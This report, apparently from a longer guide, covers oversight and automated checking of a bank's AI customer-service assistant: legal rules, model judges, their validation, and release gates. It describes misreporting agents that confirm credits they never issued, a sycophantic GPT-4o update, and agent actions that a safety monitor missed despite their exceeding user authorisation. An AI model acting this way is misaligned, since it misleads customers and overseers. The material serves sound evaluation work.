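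Annex III of the Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will not require a person to approve each credit decision. It requires case-by-case confirmation only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of a face. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions. A lender could satisfy Article 14 with a supervisor who can intervene, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody looked at the individual refusals.

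### American rules and the special treatment of refusals

California's privacy rules include their own version of the human-involvement test. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties for automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. These duties cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

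A business covered by these rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. This resembles the British approach, except that here a business can offer the appeal instead of the opt-out. Many of a bank's decisions will fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under a federal financial privacy law.

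Some American states require a person to make or review certain health insurance decisions. Under a California law in force since January 2025, an insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. Arizona requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

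These laws restrict automated denials and leave insurers much freer to automate approvals. This fits the previous section's comparison of losses, since a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment she needs now. The insurer also has a motive to look for wrong approvals but hardly any to look for wrong denials. However, a doctor who sees only proposed denials, most of them correct, may get used to agreeing.

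Federal credit law also treats refusals more strictly, but it requires the lender to give reasons, not to have a person review the decision. A lender that turns down a customer's request for a higher credit limit must generally notify her within 30 days and either state the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. An AI system can make the refusal alone if the lender can explain it accurately.

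Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024. As passed, it let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as lending, insurance and employment, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, so a company with customers in Colorado should rely on the current statute, not descriptions of the 2024 text.

The British and EU rules on automated decisions, by contrast, cover approvals as well as refusals if the decision affects the person seriously enough. One of the ICO's examples is a bank that uses profiling to decide automatically whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. The customer may welcome the offer and later be unable to repay the debt.

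### Does required review protect anyone?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who signs off each case. When something goes wrong, the blame shifts from the agency and its supplier to that official.

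Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should also have a say in whether the agency goes ahead.

Under newer legal tests, a signature isn't enough to prove that a person made the decision. The ICO looked at what hiring managers did with candidates rated red and treated the rejections as automated, despite the managers' clicks. Under a test like that, an organisation that rubber-stamps decisions has paid for reviewers but must still provide its customers with the safeguards. An organisation that can't afford proper review has a lawful alternative, so it has less reason to pretend that its staff review decisions properly.

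This answers only part of Green's objection. A regulator can investigate only a few organisations a year, and the employers in the ICO's inquiry had believed they were complying. More importantly, the five British criteria cover the reviewer's powers, training and conduct, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. A well-trained employee with full authority and twelve minutes for each case could meet all five and still miss most of the errors, as experiments on reviewers suggest can happen. The bank would have to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, as Green's proposal would require a public agency to do.

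### The card-services assistant under these tests

Suppose the bank has customers in the UK. Most of its 8,000 daily billing answers explain something without deciding anything important. Telling a customer that a disputed charge must stand might count as a decision in the ICO's broad sense, but it would rarely be a significant one. The bank can therefore decide whether to review these answers based on cost. It should be careful about what else the assistant can do, because freezing a card account on suspicion of fraud could be a significant decision.

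Whether a person or the assistant decides a refund depends on how the assistant reaches its answer. If the bank's policy says that a customer gets her money back when the same fee appears twice in a month, and the software only applies that policy, a person made the decision when the bank wrote the rule. If the assistant weighs the customer's history and judges whether her story is believable, the assistant is making the decision. Losing $20 is unlikely to have a significant effect on most people, but losing $150 might have one on someone who is about to miss her rent. The bank probably can't tell from its records who is in that position, so the safest course under the draft guidance is to offer the safeguards to everyone whose refund the assistant judges. This need not be expensive, since a bank already has to handle complaints.

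The 200 credit-limit requests are the clearest case because they closely resemble the ICO's examples. The bank should treat them as significant decisions, whether the assistant grants or refuses the increase. It can either have a person review all 200, which takes 6.7 reviewers, or automate them with safeguards.

Suppose the assistant refuses 100 of the requests, and ten of those customers ask for a person. If each review takes 24 minutes, because the reviewer also has to read what the customer sends, the ten reviews take 240 minutes a day, or two-thirds of one reviewer's daily capacity. As a middle course, the bank could review every refusal beforehand and automate the increases with safeguards. The table compares the daily cost of handling the refusals, assuming, as before, that 3% are wrong, each wrong refusal costs the customer $1,000, and staff cost $40 an hour.

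| How the bank handles 100 refusals | Cost of review | Loss from wrong refusals that stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automates them, and reviews ten after a challenge | $160 | $2,700 | $2,860 |
| Reviews all of them first and catches 60% of the errors | $800 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Reviews all of them first and catches 13.6% of the errors | $800 | $2,592 | $3,392 |

The first row assumes that wrongly refused customers are no more likely to complain than other refused customers, and that the reviewer corrects every wrong refusal that a customer complains about. The other rows leave out later complaints. If wrongly refused customers were more likely to complain, the first option would do better. With the same ten complaints a day, it would match the second option once about 39% of wrongly refused customers complained.

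The law lets the bank automate these refusals, but if its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the bank and its customers together are better off when it reviews every refusal before sending it. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, prior review is the most expensive of the three options. It may also fail the legal test if reviewers catch so few errors because they barely look, and the bank would then have to provide the safeguards as well.

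## Checks that can run without a person, and how to test them

Billing answers and small refunds make up 9,440 of the assistant's 10,000 daily cases, far too many for people to approve, so software has to find most of the errors. The cheapest checks compare an output with a fixed pattern or limit. Others look up the customer's records, and the most expensive use another AI model to judge the output. Badagi and colleagues recommend exact checks wherever an output allows them, because a model judge costs money on every call and its verdicts vary.

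Two cases illustrate what each kind of check does. One customer complains that the bank charged her a $20 late fee twice in March. The assistant proposes to refund one, since the bank's policy is to pay back a fee that appears twice in a month. Another customer asks why a $64 restaurant payment appears twice on his statement. The assistant answers that one entry is a temporary hold that will disappear within five days, and cites a page from the bank's help site.

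### Exact checks

An exact check always gives the same result for the same output. For the refund, software can confirm that the amount is a number no higher than $20 and that the request includes an account number and a reason code. For the billing answer, it can confirm that the cited page is the current version and that the text contains no full card number or forbidden phrase, such as "we guarantee". *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an IT consultancy uses to test its clients' assistants, in which checks of this kind run first. The software ignores differences in case and accents and accepts listed synonyms, so that an answer doesn't fail because of harmless differences in wording.

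A refund can pass because it is well formed and within the limit, even if the bank charged the fee only once. The billing answer can also pass but be about the wrong payment. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models that put more than 97% of their output in the required format got between 17% and 31% of the values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested ordering agents and found that forcing a small model to use the correct format reduced its rate of unsafe acceptances only from 45.0% to 41.7%. The paper advises against letting well-formed output trigger a transaction directly.

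Software can also check sources without an AI model. *AuditKIT* (2026) describes seven such checks for regulated businesses such as banks. They cover whether the documents were current on the date of the decision, whether the system was allowed to read them for this customer, and whether the numbers in the answer are right. The bank could run the checks on dates and access rights for every live case. Checking that the system found all the evidence it needed is harder, because somebody must list that evidence beforehand, which is practical only for test questions.

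The bank must also decide what happens when a check fails to run. In the system that Zeloni and colleagues describe, missing evidence never counts as a pass. If a check times out, the software records the timeout, and if a model judge returns a malformed score, the case goes to a person. Some failures, including leaked personal data and an outdated source, block a case even if someone has mistakenly set the check only to report them.

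### Rules that read the account

Software has to look at the account to find out whether the $20 refund is due. A rule can confirm that two late fees appear in March, that both belong to this customer, that the bank has not already refunded one, and that the money will go back to the account it came from.

In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) built a layer like this for customer-service agents, with 28 rules covering simulated airline, retail and telecom companies. Before a refund, for example, the software checks that the payment method appears in the records the agent has read. It then allows the action, refuses it, or returns it to the agent with the rule it broke. With one model, Kimi K2.5, the share of retail tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 24.6% to 41.2%. The rules don't account for all of this gain, because the system also gave the agent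 an organised list of the records it had read. In telecom, where customers could change settings themselves, the success rate on single attempts fell for all three models in the main comparison, perhaps because stored records went out of date.

This software does not treat a missing record as a violation unless a rule explicitly requires that record. An agent that never looked up the fee history could therefore pass the check. The bank's rule should require both March entries before it allows the refund.

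A refund that passes meets the policy as the programmers wrote it, according to the bank's records, but the records may be wrong and the programmers may have left out an exception. Rules on actions also miss anything the assistant only tells the customer. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks a support agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue one. An agent that confirms the credit anyway has taken no action for a rule to block. The bank could catch some of these errors by holding any message that mentions a completed refund unless the payment system shows one.

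Rules are less useful for the billing answer. A rule can check whether one of the $64 entries is still pending, but not whether the assistant's sentence describes that entry correctly. The bank could have the assistant supply a reason code, such as "pending duplicate", along with the text, but the rule would check only the code and not the text the customer reads.

### Model judges

A model judge can read the sentence. For the billing answer, it would receive the customer's question, the two transactions and the help page, and score whether the answer is relevant and grounded (supported by the sources). For the refund, it could check whether the customer asked for this refund and whether the message to her matches the payment.

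A pass means that a fallible model found support for the answer in the material it received. If the help page is out of date, an answer that matches it can still be wrong. Checks for policy fit have a similar weakness. In another task from the benchmark on goodwill credits, the company instructs the agent never to admit that it has denied a refund, and to say instead that the finance department has the request. A judge that checked only whether the agent followed those instructions would pass a false statement.

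Each question to the judge should cover one thing, as Badagi and colleagues recommend, so that the bank can see which requirement an answer failed. They also want some requirements to be mandatory, because otherwise a complete and polite answer could earn a high average despite stating a wrong fee.

A system can also split a decision between code and a model acting as a judge. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate in which code computes dates, amounts and counts from the records, and a model then answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the change. An answer counts against an action only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. Results were mixed on airline tasks. On telecom tasks, the share that agents completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points.

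A bank would need to change two things in that design. After sending an action back twice, the software lets the next attempt through without another check, but a refund that fails the check twice should go to a person. The developers also dropped any question on which the model confidently flagged more than 10% of trial actions as violations. They had no labels showing which actions were wrong, so they could have removed a question that was finding a common error.

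### The RAGBench experiment

Zeloni and colleagues tested how well model judges detect ungrounded answers. They used RAGBench, a public collection of questions, source documents and AI-written answers from 12 datasets. AI annotators labelled each answer for whether the documents support it, and RAGBench's makers calibrated those labels against human ones. Zeloni's team took 100 cases from each dataset and gave all 1,200 to each of two OpenAI models, the cheap gpt-4.1-nano and the stronger gpt-4o.

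They report the results as AUROC, which measures how well a score separates correct outputs from wrong ones. If the bank picks one correct and one wrong billing answer at random, AUROC is the probability that the judge gives the correct one the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC does not depend on where the bank sets its pass mark, so the bank can't use it to work out how many errors will get through at a particular mark.

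The cheap judge scored 0.603 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.634), and the stronger one scored 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807). No pass mark between 0.1 and 0.9 made the cheap judge useful. Yet its output was always in the right format and its explanations were plausible, so a manager who read a few of them would have had no reason to suspect that the scores it gave were little better than guesses.

The stronger judge's results varied by subject, from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on its best dataset. At the study's fixed pass mark, the correlation between its verdicts and the labels ranged from 0.04 to 0.62. So the bank can't assume that a judge that does well on billing answers will also do well on messages about credit limits.

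OpenAI released the two judges in 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Results for newer judges vary in similar ways, but they come from different tests and can't be compared directly with these. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant of the same name, tested a small specialised checker on 120 answers in which people had marked the invented passages. The checker's AUROC was 0.950 on question answering but only 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two kinds of task. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) used the same source of labelled answers, RAGTruth, to test Jev, a newer kind of model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's AUROC was 0.788 with a general question and 0.880 with one specifically about faithfulness to the source.

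Newer judges may err more by rejecting good answers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 624 claims, many of them deliberately altered, and the web pages they cited. The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those with the crudest. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that their sources did support. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy.

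Rejecting correct answers at those rates would create a lot of work for the bank's reviewers. If 5% of its 8,000 daily billing answers are wrong, as in the earlier example, 7,600 are correct. Holding 18% of the correct answers for review would take nearly four reviewers, and holding 47% would take about ten, compared with 22 to review every billing answer. Leung and colleagues used a single document designed to be difficult, so the bank would have to measure its own rates, which could be much lower.

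### Validating a judge

Zeloni and colleagues require a judge to be tested in each new setting before its scores influence any decision there. People label a set of real outputs as correct or wrong, and the judge scores the same outputs. Thirty cases are enough only for a rough first look. A judge that will affect decisions needs at least 100 cases, including some borderline ones, and the rarer label should make up at least 30% of the set.

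A judge that catches no errors can still score well if the test set contains too few wrong outputs. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether a model had described its own work accurately, and it agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 answers. It had labelled every answer accurate, so it missed all three inaccurate ones.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is

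κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave the same share of "correct" and "wrong" labels as before but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance, which is what the judge with 102 matches scored.

Suppose the bank tests its billing judge on 150 labelled answers, 50 of them wrong:

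| | Judge holds | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People say correct | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Total | 46 | 104 | 150 |

The judge's verdicts match people's on 134 of the 150 answers, or 89%. Chance alone would give 56%, so kappa is about 0.76. The judge's catch rate is 80%, as in the earlier example, but the sample has only 50 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Over a full day with 400 wrong billing answers, the judge might let through between about 45 and 130 of them. Before relying on the judge, the bank should decide whether it could accept 130 missed errors a day.

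Ten of the 104 answers that passed are wrong, or almost 10%. The error rate among answers released in live work should be much lower, because the bank deliberately put many errors into the test.

If 5% of billing answers are wrong, people would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen answers to find 50 errors. Customer complaints would supply errors faster, but only ones that customers noticed, and these may also be easier for a judge to catch. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the cases for human labelling at random and adjusting the judge's instructions on a separate set, so that the bank does not test the judge on the same cases it used to improve the instructions. The guide says a judge with a kappa below 0.41 is not worth using.

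At least two people should label every case independently and then settle their differences. Their agreement before settling them indicates how well a judge can be expected to do. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had two people label 100 answers, and their kappa with each other was 0.94. The judge reached 0.92 with one and 0.90 with the other, so it was nearly as consistent as a third person might be. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which examined whether models give in when users argue with them, two people reached a kappa of only 0.395, and the judge scored between 0.405 and 0.469 against them. A better judge would not have helped much, because the people did not agree on where to draw the line between labels. If the bank's labellers disagree that often, the bank should rewrite the policy before it tests a judge.

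A single agreement figure can also hide how often a judge wrongly accepts an answer, the error the bank cares about most. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared judges on 300 examples. One judge agreed with people 91.0% of the time, slightly less than two others at 92.3% and 94.3%, but it wrongly accepted only one answer, while the other judges wrongly accepted between eight and 21. A bank that chose the judge with the highest agreement would have missed the one that made the fewest of these errors.

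Confidence intervals help prevent people from trusting or rejecting a judge on too little evidence. When Zeloni and colleagues first tested their cheap judge on 300 cases, it scored 0.563, with an interval from 0.495 to 0.631. That result was consistent with guessing, and only the larger test showed that the judge was slightly better. They let a judge block cases only when its interval is narrow enough and the lower end is high enough. Until then, the judge can only send failing cases to a person.

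The validation applies to one model with one set of instructions and one pass mark. If the bank changes any of them, it has to repeat the test. It should also rerun its labelled set on a schedule, in case the company hosting the judge has changed the model.

### What the judge gets to see

Two 2026 studies tested how the material an AI checker receives affects its decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models were always shown the reviews that exposed any mistake. The researchers varied only the record of work that came with each recommendation. Some recommendations had no record, and others had one with up to eight steps in which each requirement had supposedly been checked.

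The checkers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, whatever the record claimed. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant, the share of good recommendations that the checkers rejected rose from 39% with no record to 60% with the longest. One model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review cut the worst model's rate with the longest record from 96% to 65%.

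The worst model was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so the bank couldn't have used the model's confidence to filter out its mistakes. The study does not show whether a long record would hide an error that the checker could not detect from the evidence.

Lijo varied how much evidence an AI reviewer could collect. In the experiment on drafts with nine company figures, each lookup showed the reviewer one line of a company's accounts. When he fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer's catch rate rose with each increase:

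| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Without lookups, the reviewer found no errors. In another part of the experiment, it chose how many lines to check. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. In all 16 reviews where it missed a wrong figure, it had not looked up such a line. It usually checked everything or nothing, and when Lijo correctly told it that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. The study used one model, errors that Lijo had planted, and only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

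In these experiments, judges caught more errors when given more source evidence, but made more false holds when given more description of the assistant's work. The bank should therefore have ordinary software fetch the transactions and the policy page for every case, and label each with its account and date, instead of letting the judge decide whether to look. The judge shouldn't see the assistant's own claim that it has "verified the fee schedule".

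### Fewer false holds, more misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for a judge model that checks an agent's actions before they run. The agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software, and the judge decides whether to block any action that could do damage. The judge receives the user's requests and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

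The judge works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same action at greater length and can let it through. Anthropic measured false holds on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
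|---|---|---|
| Sound actions blocked (false holds) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions allowed (misses) | 6.6% | 17% |

A second stage of this kind can only release what the first has held, so it can't reduce misses, and every wrong release adds to them. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A bank's judge could make the same mistake by treating a customer's demand for a refund as permission to pay one.

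The value of the second stage depends on how much a miss costs. If a refund judge had these error rates and 3% of refunds were wrong, the second stage would avoid about 786 false holds per 10,000 refunds and let through about 31 more errors, or roughly 25 fewer false holds for each extra miss. At $2 a review, that saves about $50 per extra miss. If reviewers would have caught 60% of those errors, each extra miss adds an average loss of $12 for a small refund and $90 for a large one. The bank should therefore use both stages for small refunds and only the first for large ones. Anthropic measured these error rates on coding work, though, so the bank's own rates could easily reverse that result.

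### Errors the judge shares with the assistant

These calculations use the judge's average catch rate, but a judge may be worst at catching exactly the errors the assistant makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept

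p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the assistant accepts 10% of false claims about fees and the judge accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5%, five times as many. If the assistant accepted every false claim that the judge did, both would accept 5%, and requiring the assistant's agreement would catch no false claims that the judge missed.

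Teams often take the judge from a different company as a precaution. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, using two methods to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate judge matters at least as much as choosing one from another company.

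Adding more judges doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so agreement among judges may be a better sign of accuracy on questions with clear answers.

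A different kind of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that Jev made.

A judge much more capable than the assistant can help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked judges to choose between two revisions of an answer, one made with a user's feedback. When a small model had written the revisions, a much stronger judge chose the one made with feedback in 80.8% of cases, compared with 67.6% when the small model judged its own work. When a large model had written them, the same strong judge chose the one made with feedback in only 54.6% of cases. A bank that uses one of the best available models as its assistant may not be able to find a much stronger judge.

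The bank can detect some shared errors without labels by testing opposite claims. It could ask both models whether "this fee is refundable" is true and, separately, whether "this fee is not refundable" is true. If both models accept both claims, both are wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, after correcting for some models' tendency to answer yes. It missed the rest because both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

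Errors in the bank's own data can get past every layer. If someone loads the wrong fee table, the assistant quotes the wrong fee, the rule checks it against the same table, and the judge finds that the source supports the answer. To catch this, the bank needs to compare the fee with something outside the system, such as the price list that customers agreed to.

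## Approving a new version

Suppose the maintenance team has rewritten the card-services assistant's instructions and moved the assistant to a newer model. The checks have run on a few hundred test cases. Some results are better than before, some are worse and some are missing. The bank now has to decide whether to switch on the new version.

### Four outcomes for a test case

Zeloni and colleagues built the gate for consultants who have to defend each release to a client. It gives every test case one of four outcomes, shown here with invented examples from the bank.

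| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | The answer passes every check that counts | The assistant refunds the duplicate fee and cites the current policy |
| Manual review | The answer fails a check that the bank has marked for review | The model judge scores a billing answer just below the pass mark |
| Block | The answer fails a check that the bank treats as critical | The answer shows another customer's card number |
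| Not evaluable | No check produced a result | The test software crashed before any check ran |

The software then combines the case results into one outcome for the version. A single blocked case blocks the version. If no case produced a result, the version is not evaluable. If any case needs review or has no result, the version goes to a person. The software promotes a version only when every case passes. An assistant that gets each case right 99% of the time would pass all of 100 cases only about 37% of the time, so a person would have to look at most versions. A bank that releases often could allow a set number of ordinary failures and still block a version over one leaked card number.

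The rule that missing evidence never counts as a pass also applies here, because an average leaves out cases with no score. Suppose the bank runs 200 cases, the judge returns no score for 20 of them, and 171 of the other 180 pass. The average is 95%, but if the 20 unscored answers are all wrong, the true figure is 85.5%. The unscored answers may well be worse than the rest, because long and complicated cases are more likely both to confuse the assistant and to make the judge time out.

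### A worse version or bad luck

Suppose nothing is missing, and the old version passed 90 of 100 test cases while the new one passes 85 of 100. The standard error of the difference, roughly the size of a typical chance fluctuation, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 percentage points. The fall is therefore only about one standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by five points or more about a third of the time.

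That doesn't clear the new version, because a version that really was five points worse would produce the same result. Zeloni and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that the new version is worse by more than a set margin:

regression risk = P(new pass rate < old pass rate − margin), given the test results.

The calculation starts by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For a version that passes k of n cases, the plausible pass rates follow the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The software repeatedly draws a random pass rate for each version from its distribution. The risk is the share of draws in which the new version's rate is lower than the other version's by more than a set margin, which is three points by default. The gate blocks the new version if the risk is at least 80%, sends it to a person if the risk is between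 50% and 80%, and takes no action if the risk is lower.

For the fall from 90 to 85, the risk is about 66%, so a person has to decide. If the bank had run 1,000 cases on each version and seen the same percentages, the risk would be about 91% and the gate would block the new version.

Zeloni's team tested the gate on simulated versions whose true quality they had set themselves. The old version passed between 80% and 90% of cases, depending on the type. The new version was five points worse, the same or five points better, and they simulated each situation 1,000 times. They compared a stricter setting of the gate, which brought in a person once the risk reached 40%, with a plain rule that released the new version if its score was no more than three points below the old version's.

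| True quality of the new version | Test cases per version | Released by the plain rule | Released by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% |
| | 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% |
| | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| | 100 | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Five points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| | 100 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

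Across all the test sizes, the plain rule released between 29% and 42% of the worsened versions, and the gate released between 22% and 35%. However, the gate also produced more false holds. With 100 cases, it stopped 30% of the unchanged versions, compared with about 23% for the plain rule.

The improvement came from the stricter setting, and the probability calculation contributed little. At its default setting, the gate released between 29.8% and 43.9% of the worsened versions, no better than the plain rule. This is expected, because the risk passes 50% at about the point where the observed fall passes three points, so the two rules make nearly the same decisions. A plain rule with a smaller margin might have done as well as the strict gate, but the simulation did not include one.

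The gate also leaves many decisions to the reviewer. With 200 cases, it blocked 36.2% of the worsened versions, sent 41.6% for review and passed the other 22.2%. If the reviewer approved half of the versions sent for review, 43% of the worsened versions would go live.

More test cases would help, and so would comparing the versions case by case, which the bank already has the data to do. Zeloni and colleagues treat the two test runs as independent even when both versions answer the same questions, and they leave a paired comparison to future work. Suppose the new version fails the same ten cases as the old one and five more. If each changed result were equally likely to be better or worse, all five would be worse about 3% of the time. If the new version instead fixes eight of the old failures and breaks 13 cases that used to pass, the totals are still 90 and 85, but at least 13 of the 21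 changes would be for the worse about 19% of the time by chance. The bank should worry much more about the first result.

### Choosing the margin

On 8,000 billing answers a day, a margin of three percentage points allows up to 240 more wrong answers, of which 48 would get past a check that catches 80%. Before it sees the test results, the bank should decide whether it can accept those 48. It should compare each candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the last release. Otherwise, five releases in a row could each lose a little under three points and still pass.

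The mix of test cases can also change whether a new version looks better. Test sets usually contain a larger share of serious cases than real traffic does, and Zeloni and colleagues let users reweight the results. Suppose the bank tests 100 billing questions, 60 refunds and 40 credit-limit requests. The new version rises from 90% to 92% on billing, stays the same on refunds and falls from 90% to 75% on credit limits. Its average score falls by two points when weighted by the test set, but rises by 1.3 points when weighted by traffic, where billing makes up 80% of cases and credit limits only 2%. Neither average justifies releasing a version that makes more than twice as many mistakes on credit limits. A separate margin for each type of case would block the release, although with only 40 credit-limit cases, the bank should test more before drawing a firm conclusion.

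### The GPT-4o update

Statistics can help only with qualities that someone has chosen to measure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update was approved.

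OpenAI had tested the new version on standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in that round. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

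OpenAI decided to launch because the users responded positively. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not working as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the experts, and OpenAI came to much the same view. Still, it is easier to see in hindsight which doubts deserved attention. The company does not report how often its testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how many good updates would be held back if it heeded them every time.

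The user trial failed for a different reason. People tend to like being agreed with, so their approval was a poor measure of sycophancy. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal for the update. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have made the model sycophantic.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or based on testers' impressions. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process. It also said it would let users who wanted to give feedback try some models before launch. It had not announced the update properly because it expected the changes to be subtle,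 and it said it would now announce even small changes and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI published these commitments a week after the mistake, before it could know how well they would work. The bank could use the same ideas with less work. If an experienced tester is uneasy about a version, it should go to manual review, and the team should spend a few days writing test cases for the tester's concerns. For example, if the tester thinks the assistant has become too eager to please, the team can write 50 conversations in which a customer presses for a refund she isn't owed and count how often each version agrees to the refund.

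Customer satisfaction is an especially unreliable measure because an assistant that pays refunds too readily will please customers. The bank can record satisfaction in its release report, but a rise should never override a failed check on refunds.

### Who has to sign

American bank regulators have long expected banks to have someone check a model before relying on it. Their main guidance was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

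The new guidance ties the amount of scrutiny to a model's materiality, which depends on how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output and what the bank uses it for. For a model of little importance, the bank may only need to list it and monitor its performance. Important models need "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limits and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

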